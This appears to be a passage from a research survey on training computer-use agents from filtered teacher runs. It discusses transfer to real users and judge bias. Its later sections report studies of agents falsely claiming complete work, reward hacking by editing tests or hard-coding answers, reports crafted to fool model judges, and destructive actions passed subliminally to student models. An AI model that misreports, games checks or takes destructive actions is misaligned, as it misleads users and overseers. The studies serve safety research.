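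The *MAI-UI Technical Report* (2025) describes a phone agent trained on both its own successful runs and new runs from people and other agents. Its own successes make it more reliable at tasks it can already solve in one of several attempts, while the new runs extend the range of tasks it can solve. The developers therefore mix the two in every training round.

### Does variety shrink over repeated rounds?

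If self-training narrows a model, the model should solve more tasks on its first attempt, but further attempts should help less. Researchers check for this using *pass@K*, the share of tasks that at least one of $K$ attempts solves. A narrowed model can score higher on pass@1 but lower on pass@16, because it repeats the same approach in all sixteen attempts.

The clearest results for screen-based agents don't show this loss. Lin and colleagues found that three rounds of fine-tuning on successful runs improved UI-Voyager's results at every value of $K$ they measured. But several larger models supplied runs in the first round, which may have added variety that the student lacked. EvoCUA also outperformed its base model at every $K$ tested, with the largest gain, 4.9 points, at $K=16$, but its training combined filtered imitation with preference training.

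Pass@K is also an imperfect measure of variety here, because the same actions can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. A model with only one method can therefore still score higher with more attempts.

Other agents show diminishing returns. *SE-GA* (2026) trained a screen-based agent for three rounds, and the improvement slowed between the second and third. Its developers suspect that the agent's memory had filled up with similar successes. *Learning to Reason and Use Tools through Unsupervised Fine-Tuning in Task-Oriented Dialog* (2026) trained a tool-using dialogue agent on its own top-rated runs. The first round increased the number of such runs by 55% in one domain and 43% in the other. Later gains were smaller, and the sixth round made the agent worse. Loss of variety could explain both results, but so could noisy labels or a shortage of tasks left to learn.

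Most direct measurements of narrowing come from settings other than computer use. *When Reasoning Narrows the Move* (2026) fine-tuned language models on board games and found that they lost more variety in their moves than their accuracy required. Training on several equally good moves for each position preserved some of that variety. Developers of computer-use models could keep several different successful runs for each task. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that training reasoning models on solved questions also reduced the variety of their answers to unsolved ones. If the same happens in agents, extra attempts at hard tasks would become less useful with every round of training.

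*RAGEN-2* (2026) lists warning signs from earlier research for agents trained by reinforcement learning: repeated attempts at one task become alike, different tasks get the same plan template, and later steps become mechanical. Wang and colleagues recorded a related collapse in their screen-based student after one stage of imitation on a small set of converted runs from its teacher, a different agent. The student's choices became so predictable that reinforcement learning struggled to restore exploration, and its score fell further, to 14.7%. No published study appears to have measured how the variety of a screen-based agent's actions changes over several rounds of training on its own filtered successes.

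## Do the trained models do better on what real users ask for?

A student model can learn everything in its training runs and still disappoint people whose software or requests differ from those in the runs. Suppose developers train a student on runs recorded in a sandboxed copy of the tent shop. They could test it on a new task in the same copy, such as finding the lightest tent. They could also test it in the real shop, where the layout has changed and an advertisement covers half the page. Or they could let a customer type "need something for two of us for a festival, not heavy, cheapish" and ask whether the customer is happy with the result.

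Success on one of these tests doesn't guarantee success on the others. Most published results are for new tasks in familiar software. There is less evidence on moving from copies of websites to live ones, and very little of it comes from requests people made for their own purposes.

### How much of the teacher's ability the student keeps

Awadallah and colleagues tested their Fara1.5 students and the GPT-5.4 teacher on three sets of live-website tasks. WebTailBench has separate scores for process and outcome.

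| Test | Fara1.5-9B | Fara1.5-27B | Teacher | 9B student's share of the teacher's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | 86.6% | 89.3% | 93.4% | 93% |
| Online-Mind2Web | 63.4% | 72.3% | 83.4% | 76% |
| WebTailBench v1.5, process | 64.5% | 72.9% | 79.6% | 81% |
| WebTailBench v1.5, outcome | 32.3% | 40.2% | 57.4% | 56% |

The smaller student nearly matches its teacher on WebVoyager but reaches just over half of the teacher's outcome score on WebTailBench. The 27-billion-parameter student, trained on the same data, reaches 70% of that score, so part of the gap comes from the smaller student's size rather than the choice of runs.

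On WebTailBench, which scores process and outcome separately, 72% of the teacher's runs that passed on process also had the right outcome. For the 9-billion-parameter student, the figure was only 50%, so the student often works sensibly but still ends with the wrong result.

The training filter may contribute to this, because its correctness check on live websites uses only the process score. If the teacher's runs on training tasks resembled its runs on WebTailBench, 28% of those that passed this check would have ended with the wrong result. The share among the runs kept for training could be lower, because the other two checks reject some of these failures. Some failures are harmless to copy, such as an honest report that a product is sold out.

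Differences between the judges distort the comparison too. With a judge of recall $r$ and false positive rate $f$, an agent whose true success rate is $s$ gets a measured score of

$$m = f + (r-f)\,s.$$

The measured gap between two agents is therefore $r-f$ times the real gap. In the audit of judges on Fara-7B's runs, $r-f$ was about 0.3 for WebVoyager's judge, a little under 0.5 for Online-Mind2Web's, and between 0.6 and 0.7 for the Universal Verifier, which WebTailBench's judge is based on. At those rates, the measured gaps between the 9-billion-parameter student and its teacher would mean real gaps of roughly 23, 43 and 39 points, respectively.

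The judge's error rates can't hold exactly here, because a judge that rejects 12% of successes could not give the teacher a score of 93.4%. But a lenient judge probably makes the gap between the student and its teacher on WebVoyager look smaller than it is.

Even the ranking of two agents can depend on the test. Awadallah and colleagues also tested GPT-5 as a web agent, giving it screenshots with the clickable items labeled. Fara1.5-9B scored higher than GPT-5 on Online-Mind2Web (63.4% to 57.7%) but lower on WebVoyager (86.6% to 90.6%) and on WebTailBench outcomes (32.3% to 45.1%).

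### New tasks in familiar applications

Students transfer best to new tasks in applications they have practised on. Awadallah and colleagues generated separate test tasks for their six synthetic environments and removed any overlap with the training tasks. Fara1.5-9B solved 71.8% of the test tasks on average and its teacher solved 79.4%, so the student reached 90% of its teacher's score.

The older Fara-7B, trained only on the open web, solved 18.8%. Awadallah and colleagues take this as evidence that skills learned on the open web transfer poorly to applications behind a login. That may be true, but Fara-7B was also a weaker model in general, which could explain some of its low score.

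It had also learned never to take an irreversible step, such as submitting a form, but some tasks in the synthetic environments require one. Some of its failures may therefore reflect caution rather than unfamiliarity. A cleaner test would be to train Fara1.5-9B without the synthetic environments and then evaluate it on them, but Awadallah and colleagues don't appear to report one.

*OS-Wizard* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger gain on specialised scientific software, such as a molecule viewer and a map-analysis program. The agents that collected the runs read tutorials for each application and saved snapshots of promising screens so that they could return to them and try other actions. They could also send commands in the application's own language instead of clicking through menus. The collection contains 10,919 runs, averaging five steps each.

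Training on these runs raised a 27-billion-parameter model's score on ScienceBoard, a test of using scientific software, from 5.9% to 64.1%. People scored 59.8%, and GPT-5.6-Sol, the strongest of the models used to collect the runs, scored 42.6%.

The written commands account for much of the gain. The student scored 55.0% when trained on 20,000 steps drawn from all the runs, but 26.6% when trained on the same number of steps from runs that contained no commands. The student also improved on tasks where commands weren't available. Its score on astronomy tasks rose from 12.1% to 52.5%, even though the astronomy program, Celestia, has no command interface that the agent could use.

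The improvement may also look more remarkable than it is because the starting score was only 5.9%. A newer model of the same size and family, Qwen3.8-27B, scored 42.0% without any of this training. The older model may have had much of the necessary ability but been unable to apply it well in these programs.

On OSWorld, which covers ordinary desktop work, the student's score using only the mouse and keyboard rose from 39.1% to 42.9% after training, or about 14 more tasks out of 369. If the two scores were independent, the standard error of their difference would be about 3.6 points, so the improvement could be chance. Even a real gain wouldn't show that practice with scientific software helps with office work, because nearly a third of the training steps came from general-purpose applications. The training didn't damage the student's general ability, but nearly all of the benefit was in the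 kind of software it had practised on.

### From copies to live websites

To test whether practice on synthetic websites carries over to real ones, Awadallah and colleagues built copies of four WebVoyager sites, recorded the teacher's runs in them, and fine-tuned a 9-billion-parameter model on the accepted runs and a small number of runs from unrelated sites. They then tested the model on the live sites. The control model trained only on the runs from unrelated sites.

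| Live site | Control | With runs from the copies | Fara1.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allrecipes | 87.5% | 92.5% | 96.7% |
| Apple | 68.8% | 81.3% | 85.4% |
| Hugging Face | 59.5% | 73.0% | 87.4% |
| GitHub | 75.6% | 85.4% | 88.6% |
| Combined | 73.4% | 83.4% | 89.8% |

Judging by the percentages, there were about 150 tasks, so training on the copies helped the model solve roughly 15 more. Its score rose on every site, even though the live sites had advertisements, delays and layouts that the copies lacked. This is good evidence that what a model learns in a copy can be useful on the real site.

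The result is weaker evidence that the resemblance between copy and site caused the gain. The model that used the copies trained on more data than the control, so some of the gain could come from extra practice on any website. A fairer control would have trained on the same number of extra runs, taken from copies of unrelated sites. If those runs produced no gain, developers would know that the student had learned about these four sites in particular.

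The experiment also used sites that anyone can visit, because researchers can check the results there. Synthetic environments are mainly meant to prepare a student for email, calendars and other software behind a login. Fara1.5's practice inbox belongs to an invented employee of a small IT firm, with consistent meetings, projects and colleagues. A real inbox may be messier, with years of old newsletters and several contacts who share a first name. Awadallah and colleagues don't report how well a student trained on the invented inbox handles a real one.

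### Agent runs compared with human recordings

Jung and colleagues trained UI-TARS-1.5-7B separately on their ProCUA-SFT agent runs and on the human recordings in AgentNet. Training on the agent runs raised the model's OSWorld score from 26.3% to 45.0%, while training on the human recordings lowered it to between 8% and 10%.

The AgentNet training was much shorter, however, at 750 steps compared with about 4,800. After about 700 steps on unbalanced ProCUA runs, the model scored only 27.3%. At roughly equal training length, the agent runs led by about 17 points, mostly because training on AgentNet had made the model worse. The other 18 points of the final lead came from training about seven times longer on a larger collection.

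Jung and colleagues point out that ProCUA's runs are longer than AgentNet's, averaging about 30 steps compared with fewer than 20, and that they rely more on the keyboard. Clicks make up 41% of the actions in ProCUA and 63% in AgentNet. Unlike a click, a keyboard shortcut doesn't depend on hitting the right spot on the screen.

But ProCUA also resembles the test much more closely. Nearly half of its labelled runs use LibreOffice, a free office suite, and another fifth combine several applications. Jung and colleagues acknowledge that both kinds of task are common in OSWorld. Some of their runs start from OSWorld's example set-ups, with the same applications open and the same files available. Jung and colleagues don't appear to report a check for overlap between their generated tasks and the test tasks, or a score on any other test of complete tasks.

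AgentNet's recordings are less similar to the OSWorld test. Only about 5,000 of its 22,600 public recordings come from Ubuntu, the operating system OSWorld uses, and its developers, Wang and colleagues, kept the recorded tasks separate from OSWorld's. They found that models trained on Ubuntu recordings did better on OSWorld, while models trained on Windows and macOS recordings did better on a Windows test.

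Wang and colleagues nonetheless obtained good results from human recordings. Their largest model, OpenCUA-72B, scored 45.0% on OSWorld-Verified, compared with 5.0% for the general model they started from. The 32-billion-parameter version rose from 3.9% to 34.8%. Training also included general text, practice at locating items on the screen, and recordings that aren't in the public release. The largest model was also trained on 8,000 runs by an agent, so its score doesn't measure the value of human data alone.

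Smaller experiments isolate some of the causes. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 11.5% when its training examples contained short reasoning, and 15.3% when the reasoning also included checks for mistakes and plans to correct them. In another comparison, training on reasoning written at one level of detail led to a score of 13.1%, and mixing three levels raised it to 18.5%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote all of this reasoning, so the successful method combines human actions with a model's explanations.

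Recordings from other operating systems also appeared to help. A student trained on 7,000 Ubuntu recordings scored 9.8%. After Wang and colleagues added 17,000 recordings from Windows and macOS and another 3,000 from Ubuntu, the score rose to 18.5%. The extra Ubuntu recordings must explain some of the increase, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that AgentNet is harmful in general.

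The choice of starting model could explain the conflict. Wang and colleagues began with general models that could barely operate a computer, so the models could learn from almost any competent recording. UI-TARS-1.5-7B, by contrast, was already a trained computer-use agent with its own style of reasoning and action. The early drop in the ProCUA student's score suggests that imitating a different style can disrupt such a model before it helps. But the AgentNet student's score had levelled off by the end of its 750 steps, so more of the same data might not have helped.

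To find out whether agents' runs are better training data than people's, researchers would have to record both doing the same tasks, add the same kind of reasoning to both sets of runs, and train a copy of one general model on each set for equally long. They would also need a test that resembles neither set more than the other. Jung and colleagues' result is good evidence that ProCUA works well for this model on this test, but much weaker evidence that agents' runs are better training data than people's.

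### A few human runs with a model's suggestions

Human runs can also be combined with model-generated data. *Efficient Agent Training for Computer Use* (He, Jin and Liu, 2025) started with only 312 tasks, which two people recorded on Windows in one day. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote reasoning for each human action. For each screen in the recordings, it then suggested nine other actions the person might have taken, with reasoning for each. Nobody carried out the suggestions. The human actions and the alternatives all became training examples, about 27,000 in total.

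He et al. trained PC Agent-E, a 72-billion-parameter model, on these examples and compared it with versions trained on other data. They tested the models on the 141 tasks in WindowsAgentArena-V2.

| Training data | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 14.9% |
| 312 human runs | 17.2% |
| 3,120 complete runs by Claude on the same tasks | 26.2% |
| 312 human runs and 2,808 complete runs by Claude | 26.9% |
| Human runs with nine suggestions per step | 36.0% |

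The student trained on the enriched human runs scored about ten points, or 14 tasks, higher than one trained only to imitate Claude. The enriched runs took 3 hours to produce, compared with 900 for the Claude runs. The student also beat Claude's own score of 32.6%, but by only five tasks. Awadallah and colleagues describe a teacher's score as a rough upper limit for a student trained by imitation, but PC Agent-E and OS-Wizard's student both outscored their teachers. The limit need not hold when the training data contains something extra, such as human runs or tutorials.

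He and colleagues attribute the advantage over plain imitation to the quality of the screens. In the enriched data, each example starts from a screen that a person reached during a successful run, so Claude's mistakes can't accumulate as they do in its complete runs.

The comparison put plain imitation at a disadvantage, however, because He and colleagues used all 3,120 of Claude's runs and describe no filter for success. Claude solved only a third of the test tasks, so many of its training runs probably failed. Keeping only the successful runs might have closed part of the gap. The experiment supports using human runs as a base, but it doesn't show that they beat a filtered collection of agent runs.

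Training on the Windows data had mixed results on OSWorld, which runs on Linux. The overall score rose from 11.1% to 14.9%. On tasks that can be completed, the score more than doubled, from 4.4% to 10.9%, so the model learned something that applies to another operating system, though its score remained low. On impossible tasks, where the agent gets credit for declaring failure, the score fell from 86.7% to 63.3%. The untrained model had done well on these because it gave up often. Only 30 of the 369 tasks are impossible, but they supplied well over half of its successes.

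The benefit was smaller for a 7-billion-parameter student, whose score on the Windows test rose from 5.0% to 6.4%, a gain of two tasks. When He and colleagues raised the larger student's step limit from 30 to 50, its score fell from 36.0% to 31.4%, because it kept working after it had finished and sometimes undid the result. More than 90% of the human runs had 15 steps or fewer, so the student had seen few examples of when to stop a long task.

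### The same judge in training and testing

A student's score can also rise because the student has learned to produce runs that the judge accepts, even if they fail the task. WebTailBench's process score comes from a judge with the same design and 0.8 threshold as Fara1.5's filter for live websites. If a judge of this design wrongly accepts a certain kind of failure, such failures enter the training data, the student learns to produce them, and the test counts them as successes.

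Training could raise the student's $f$ in the earlier formula as well as its true success rate $s$. Suppose a student succeeds on 40% of tasks, and the judge accepts 85% of successes and 10% of failures. Its measured score is 40%. If training then teaches the student to produce failures that the judge accepts 30% of the time, the score rises to 52%, even though the student still succeeds on 40% of tasks.

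The published results show no clear sign that the shared judge inflated scores. Fara1.5-9B scored 29.3 points higher than Fara-7B on Online-Mind2Web and 13.1 higher on WebVoyager, which both use other judges. On WebTailBench, which uses the shared judge, its process score was 15.7 points higher. The failure rate fell by 44% on Online-Mind2Web, 49% on WebVoyager and 31% on WebTailBench. If the shared judge had inflated the results substantially, WebTailBench might be expected to show the largest drop.

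But the tests differ in difficulty, which could still hide a moderate effect. Different automatic judges can also share a weakness, such as trusting the agent's own account of what it did. A student that learned to exploit that weakness would score higher on all three tests. The simplest check is to have people judge a sample of runs from before and after training without telling them which model produced each one.

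Browserbase, Microsoft's browser-hosting partner, used human reviewers to evaluate the earlier model, Fara-7B. In *training computer use models in the real world with microsoft*, they checked the screenshots and final state for all 595 tasks in an updated version of WebVoyager, with up to five retries allowed. They found that Fara-7B significantly outperformed similar open models. UI-TARS-1.5-7B did much worse than its published scores, and a model judge had passed some of its runs that human reviewers would have marked as failures.

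This is useful independent support for Fara-7B's lead, although Browserbase was Microsoft's commercial partner and had an interest in a good result. Also, human judges can tell whether an agent completed a task, but not whether anyone would have asked for it.

### How invented requests differ from people's own

Awadallah and colleagues try to make their training tasks realistic. Their generator draws on 18 categories of website, with popular sites appearing more often. It uses six levels of complexity, from 1–5 steps to 100 or more, and six styles of phrasing, including casual wording, ambiguous wording, and the kind of fragments people type on a phone. It also picks one of 15 purposes, such as comparing products or filling in a form, and one of eight types of user, such as a student on a budget. One request is "just need the GCP Docs page for Cloud Billing".

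These requests sound much more natural than formal test instructions, but developers chose the categories, and a language model decided whether each request was realistic. Awadallah and colleagues don't describe comparing the resulting mix with a record of what people ask a browser agent to do. The coverage tracker can show, for instance, that 10% of the tasks involve travel, but not whether that matches the share of travel tasks in real requests.

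The mix matters because the student's ability varies so much between kinds of task. If $u_k$ is the share of a user's requests that are of kind $k$, and $s_k$ is the student's success rate on that kind, the user's overall success rate is

$$S_{\text{user}} = \sum_k u_k\,s_k.$$

If its measured scores hold for real requests, Fara1.5-9B would succeed on about 59% of a user's requests when half are like WebVoyager's tasks and half are like WebTailBench's. It would succeed on about 38% if nine in ten were like WebTailBench's and the rest like WebVoyager's. Developers need a sample of actual requests to tell which estimate is closer.

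The simulated user in Fara1.5's training is also more helpful than many real users. It is instructed to follow up with tasks that are very well specified, slightly simpler than the original, and possible without logging in. A real customer shopping for a tent might reply "no, the other one" and expect the agent to work out which tent they mean.

The tests have no user. When Fara1.5 asks a question, the testing software sends a fixed reply telling it to continue without inventing information or crossing a critical point. This keeps runs from stalling, but it means the main scores don't measure whether Fara1.5 asks good questions or uses the answers properly, which is much of the purpose of training it on conversations with the user. Awadallah and colleagues mention internal studies in which users had smoother interactions and better control over their tasks, but they publish no numbers from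 them.

*PersonaCUABench* (2026) narrows the gap in phrasing with another kind of simulation. It gives a model a description of a person and an expert's checklist for a task, then has the model ask for help as that person would. The prompt includes a warning that most people would never phrase a request as the expert did, and it lets the model leave out details the person wouldn't think to mention. A student that needs the name of a website or the order of the steps would struggle with such requests. The tasks still come from experts, so the benchmark can test how well an agent handles people's wording but not whether it can do what they most want done.

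*BrowserArena* (2025) collected requests directly from people. Participants from the paid research platform Prolific submitted web tasks and voted for the agent that did each one better. The study found a significant gap between these votes and the preferences of models acting as judges, so developers who use a model's verdict to choose training runs may not be choosing the ones users would prefer.

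These requests aren't a sample of everyday use either. The researchers told participants to submit tasks that involve interacting with websites and to avoid anything a search page or a chatbot could answer. That suits a test of web agents, but people who use an agent at home may well ask it simple questions too. Participants who have to think of a task for a study may also care less about the result than people who need the task done.

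*CoArena* (2026) extends the idea to desktop software. Users submit their own instructions and can attach files or give a starting web address. Two agents attempt each task, and the user chooses between the runs without knowing which agent produced which. The attached files make the tasks more varied than those in tests where everyone starts from the same prepared documents.

Votes of this kind rank agents but don't measure how often they succeed. An agent that completes two tasks in ten can win most of its comparisons against one that completes none. *BrowserArena* also leaves out votes that rate both agents as bad, because it is meant to measure partial progress. A user deciding whether to trust an agent with a purchase needs to know how often it fails, as well as how it compares with other agents.

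The ordinary tests leave open whether filtering helps with the requests users bring. To find out, developers could enter two student models in blind comparisons, one trained on filtered runs and the other on an equal number of unfiltered runs, but otherwise identical. If users also recorded whether each result met their need, the comparison would show how much filtering helps, if at all.

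## What unwanted behaviour the recorded runs can teach

An agent may order the right tent but make up a phone number to get past the order form. The customer may be satisfied without knowing this, and a judge that checks only the basket won't detect it. If developers keep the run, the student model learns to make up phone numbers.

Bad conduct that students learn from recorded runs can raise their test scores. An agent that invents a missing detail finishes some tasks that a more honest agent would interrupt to ask about, and one that claims success without evidence persuades some judges. Developers notice the clumsiness that students pick up from failed runs, such as clicking a dead button repeatedly, because it lowers scores.

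An outcome filter can also make unwanted behaviour more common in the data if that behaviour passes more often than honest work. Suppose the teacher cheats in 1% of attempts and 90% of those pass. If 90% of honest attempts also pass, cheating stays at 1% of the filtered data. On a hard task where only 10% of honest attempts pass, it rises to about 8%.

### False reports of success

If the recorded screens don't support the agent's final report, the student learns to claim things it hasn't seen, even when the report is true. A large teacher may have memorized a popular tent's weight and state it without opening the product page. A small student that copies this habit is more likely to get the weight wrong.

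Even the strongest agents often misreport their work. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked command-line agents built on twelve models to review sets of files and describe the scope of their review. The files fitted within each model's input limit, and a file counted as opened if the agent saw even one line unique to it. In 774 of 1,140 runs, the agents left at least one file unopened. They falsely claimed a complete review in 409 of those runs, did not mention the gap in 213, and admitted it in 152. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file.

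The choice of teacher therefore matters. Claude Opus 5 disclosed that the review was incomplete in 25 of its 61 incomplete reviews, and GPT-5.6-sol did so in 3 of 59. Smyth and colleagues didn't test what causes the missing disclosures or whether a student model would inherit the behaviour. Their agents also worked with files instead of screens.

Some false reports follow work that is mostly sound, which makes them hard to filter out. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that passed 225 tests, sent its changes to the wrong place and reported "Done". In that study, 69.3% of the false claims overstated what the work had achieved. Developers of computer-use models could look for such claims by comparing each report with the record of the run. If the agent says it compared five tents, the record should contain evidence about all five.

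### When the agent has to ask

Fara1.5's developers use their check on critical points to address invented details and unwanted purchases. Fara-7B only had to stop at such points, but Fara1.5 must also learn to continue once the user approves.

Awadallah and colleagues sort tasks by three questions. Did the user authorise the irreversible action? Did the user give all the details of the task? Did the user supply all the personal information it needs? The answers produce eight types. A language model answers the questions from the request and from screenshots of the pages the agent visited, because the request alone doesn't show which fields a form requires. Here are four of the types, with invented requests:

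| Permission | Task details | Personal information | Request | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | "Order me a tent." | Ask for the missing details as each page requires them, then ask before paying |
| No | Yes | Yes | The user names the tent and gives an address and payment details | Fill in everything, then ask before paying |
| Yes | No | Yes | "Order a tent to this address with this card. You can place the order." | Ask which tent, then place the order |
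| Yes | Yes | Yes | The user gives every detail and says to place the order | Place the order without stopping |

The verifier adds the task's type to its scoring guide, and a separate check compares the agent's behaviour with what that type requires. The developers reject any run that crosses a critical point without approval.

Runs on live websites may still pass the filter with less serious additions, such as a warranty the user didn't request, because Rosset and colleagues' process score deducts only some of the points for them.

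Awadallah and colleagues report that all three Fara1.5 models refused all 111 harmful tasks in WebTailBench-Refusals. However, some of the training data were reworded tasks from that benchmark. The result shows that the models learned to refuse those kinds of request, but it is weaker evidence that they would refuse unfamiliar kinds. Even without the overlap, 111 refusals out of 111 would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 2.7%.

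Awadallah and colleagues also found that the models were no less likely than Fara-7B to stop at critical points, though they give no figures. That test can't show whether the models proceed correctly once they have approval. The researchers don't appear to report how often the models refuse harmless requests or ask needless questions, and they don't compare Fara1.5 with a model trained without the critical-point check. These are still the most relevant results for computer-use agents, because the experiments below used text or code agents, or plain chat models.

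### Weaker refusals after harmless training

Training on harmless runs can make a model more willing to carry out harmful requests. Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned three small models on ordinary web tasks, with the pages supplied as text. They then tested the models on 165 ordinary tasks and 63 harmful ones, such as illegal file sharing. Each cell shows the rate before and after training:

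| Model | Ordinary tasks completed | Harmful tasks completed | Harmful tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.4% → 22.4% | 23.8% → 61.9% | 31.7% → 7.9% |
| GLM-4-9B | 5.5% → 17.0% | 27.0% → 54.0% | 3.2% → 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.0% → 7.3% | 14.3% → 57.1% | 3.2% → 12.7% |

On web tasks, only Llama became less likely to refuse after training, though Hahm and colleagues conclude that training weakened the models' safety. GLM and Qwen had rarely refused before training, so they completed more harmful tasks mostly because they had become more skilled. Llama refused 15 fewer harmful tasks and completed 24 more, so the drop in refusals can't explain its whole increase either.

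The evidence from code-writing agents is stronger. All three models refused less often after training, as did two commercial models, although GPT-4o-mini's refusal rate fell only from 40% to 37%. Llama completed 71.8% of the ordinary tasks both before and after training, but its completion rate on harmful tasks rose from 43% to 66%, so greater skill is a less likely explanation for these results.

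Part of the reason the trained models refuse less may be that they begin their answers differently. Before training, every refusal Llama gave on the harmful web tasks began with "I cannot". The runs used for fine-tuning begin with actions, so the model learns to begin that way too. When Hahm and colleagues forced the trained Llama model to start with "I can't", it refused all the harmful web tasks, but its success on ordinary ones fell from 22.4% to 10.3%.

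They therefore searched for a better opening. A language model proposed five openings in each of 20 rounds, and each was scored on how often the agent refused harmful tasks and completed ordinary ones. The best openings raised refusal rates by an average of 68 percentage points on web tasks and 45 on code tasks, while success on ordinary tasks fell by about 1.8 points. Placement also affected refusals. For Llama on the web tasks, the refusal rate was 79% with an optimised text at the start of the model's answer and 14% with one at the end of the user's request.

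The web tasks are the closest of these experiments to computer use, since the students imitated harmless runs on websites. The main differences are that the agents read text instead of screenshots and that the models are old. Fara1.5's developers tried a different remedy, mixing refusals into the training data, but they haven't published a comparison that isolates the effect of the refusals.

### Cheating that passes the check

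*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) measures what happens when a few cheating runs get past an outcome filter. The model solves an arithmetic puzzle by editing a program, but it can also edit the test, for instance to make it always report success. A separate calculation, hidden from the student during training, shows whether the answer is right.

OpenAI's o4-mini produced about 16,000 solutions, of which 15,599 passed the test. About 1.2% of the passing solutions (fewer than 200) were unprompted cheats. Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned small models on all the passing solutions, then applied reinforcement learning with the editable test as the reward.

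After fine-tuning, the models almost never cheated on the puzzle, so a developer who tested them at that point would have seen little sign of trouble. Several then learned to cheat during reinforcement learning, and Qwen2.5-7B ended up cheating on more than 96% of the problems. It didn't learn to cheat when it went through reinforcement learning without the fine-tuning.

Some models learned little of this behaviour. Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero, and the smaller Llama-3.2-3B stayed below 20%. But in a second experiment, Llama-3.2-3B reached about 80% when at least 5% of its 2,000 training examples were cheats.

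The cheating also spread to other programming problems. Khalifa and colleagues tested the models on HumanEval, a standard coding test, and measured the share of solutions passing the visible tests that relied on cheating. For Qwen2.5-7B, it rose from 3% before any training to 38% after both stages. The models cheated on HumanEval by writing the expected answers directly into their programs, rather than by rewriting the test as the model had on the puzzle.

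Removing every cheating example before fine-tuning worked best. Qwen2.5-7B then hardly cheated during reinforcement learning and solved about 78% of the puzzles honestly, more than under any other remedy. Penalising detected cheats during reinforcement learning also worked, reducing cheating on HumanEval from 38% to 15%. Written warnings suppressed cheating too, but the honest success rate fell to about 40% with the milder warning and to zero with the stricter one.

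A computer-use agent usually can't edit the program that checks its work, but it can write a report that misleads a model judge. CUA-Master follows the same sequence of imitation and then reinforcement learning, so a few deceptive reports in the imitation stage could affect the reinforcement learning stage. Most judges wrongly accept far more than 1.2% of the runs they keep, though many of the wrongly accepted runs contain honest mistakes rather than cheating. The best remedy is more practical in synthetic environments, where developers can compare the agent's report with the database.

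### Cheating learned from honest answers

A model can learn to cheat even when every final answer in its training data is honest. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, GPT-4o-mini solved coding problems that each included one incorrect test. A prompt told it to pass the tests even if that meant special-casing the incorrect ones, and it did so 28% of the time. Ariana Azarbal, who ran the experiment, then kept 146 honest solutions, checked many of them by hand, and fine-tuned the same model on them without that prompt.

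The trained model cheated more than the original on new problems of the same kind. When the prompt stayed in the training data, cheating fell. The written reasoning probably transmitted the behaviour, since half of the honest solutions mentioned the tests, and 32% stated an intention to pass them. Without the prompt in the training data, the model learned to mention the tests without being asked. Training on the programs without the reasoning would test this explanation, but the experiment didn't include that comparison.

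The effect depends on the student model. The same data made GPT-4o cheat more but reduced cheating in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had already cheated often. Even so, every model cheated more when trained on data without the prompt than on data with it.

This was a small experiment with chat models writing short programs. It is relevant to computer use because developers train students on the teacher's thoughts, and some remove the instructions that shaped those thoughts. StepFun's researchers, for example, give the agent a guide and leave it out of the training examples. An ordinary guide should do no harm, but one that explains what the checking program looks for could teach the student to think about the check instead of the task. Azarbal has since proposed doing the reverse, generating answers under a prompt that discourages bad behaviour and then training the model on those answers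 with a more permissive prompt.

### Does cheating lead to other misconduct?

*Emergent misalignment* occurs when training on one narrow kind of misconduct makes a model misbehave in unrelated situations. The evidence that training on test cheating has this effect is mixed. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), GPT-4o trained on 6,000 programs that cheated their tests scored 0% on the main measure of misalignment, but showed some misbehaviour on more specific evaluations covering lying about tools, sabotaging oversight and inventing facts.

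Attempts to prevent misalignment have also had mixed results. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports that preparatory training on synthetic documents didn't stop misalignment from spreading after a model learned to cheat. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports better results with models trained to write insecure code. These models mastered the task before the wider misalignment appeared, so stopping training early could prevent it. For GPT-4o, a much lower learning rate removed 76.5% of the misalignment and preserved 97.7% of the task performance.

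None of these studies tested computer-use agents. Stopping training early is also less promising when the recorded runs themselves contain the misconduct, such as false reports, because a student model that has learned to imitate those runs well has already learned to make false reports.

### Traits that survive filtering

A student model may pick up a teacher's tendencies from runs that never show them. This effect is called *subliminal learning*. In the original demonstrations, a model told to love cats wrote lists of numbers, and a student trained on those numbers sometimes came to prefer cats.

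In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) tested this with agents that call software tools. They trained a teacher model to delete files and accounts, then had it write 400 short plans for tasks where deletion was never appropriate. They discarded every plan that named a destructive tool or matched any of 25 word patterns, such as "remove" or "clean". They then trained copies of the original model on the remaining plans.

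In a simulated environment where the tools really ran, the students irreversibly destroyed something in 33.9% of their attempts at ambiguous tasks. The rate was 6.4% for the untrained model and 11.2% for a control student whose teacher had learned reversible actions in the same format. A language model that screened the data for destructive intent removed only one of 1,200 plans, and the effect persisted.

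The size of the effect is very uncertain. In a single-step version of the test, three students trained the same way chose a destructive action first in 8.8%, 37.8% and 59.8% of trials. Dang and colleagues also used Terminal-Bench to test for a related habit, giving every user full access to a file. The student did this first in only 2 of 26 tasks, which could be chance.

The researchers couldn't identify what in the training data passed on the habit. The filter may have contributed, because it removed between 39% and 84% of the teacher's plans, and the remaining set of tasks could contain information that no single plan reveals. But the effect also appeared in larger models whose data the filter left mostly intact.

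Dixit (2026), in *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*, removed individual steps instead of whole runs. Gemini 2.5 Flash generated about 1,000 tool-use runs in which the agent sometimes did harm, such as slowing down an unrelated program. Dixit then trained Llama 3.3 70B on different versions of the data and measured how often it leaked confidential information in an unrelated scenario:

| Training runs | Leaked information |
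|---|---|
| None | 4.6% |
| A public tool-use dataset | 7.3% |
| Harmless from the start, generated by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.0% |
| Harmless from the start, generated by Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.5% |
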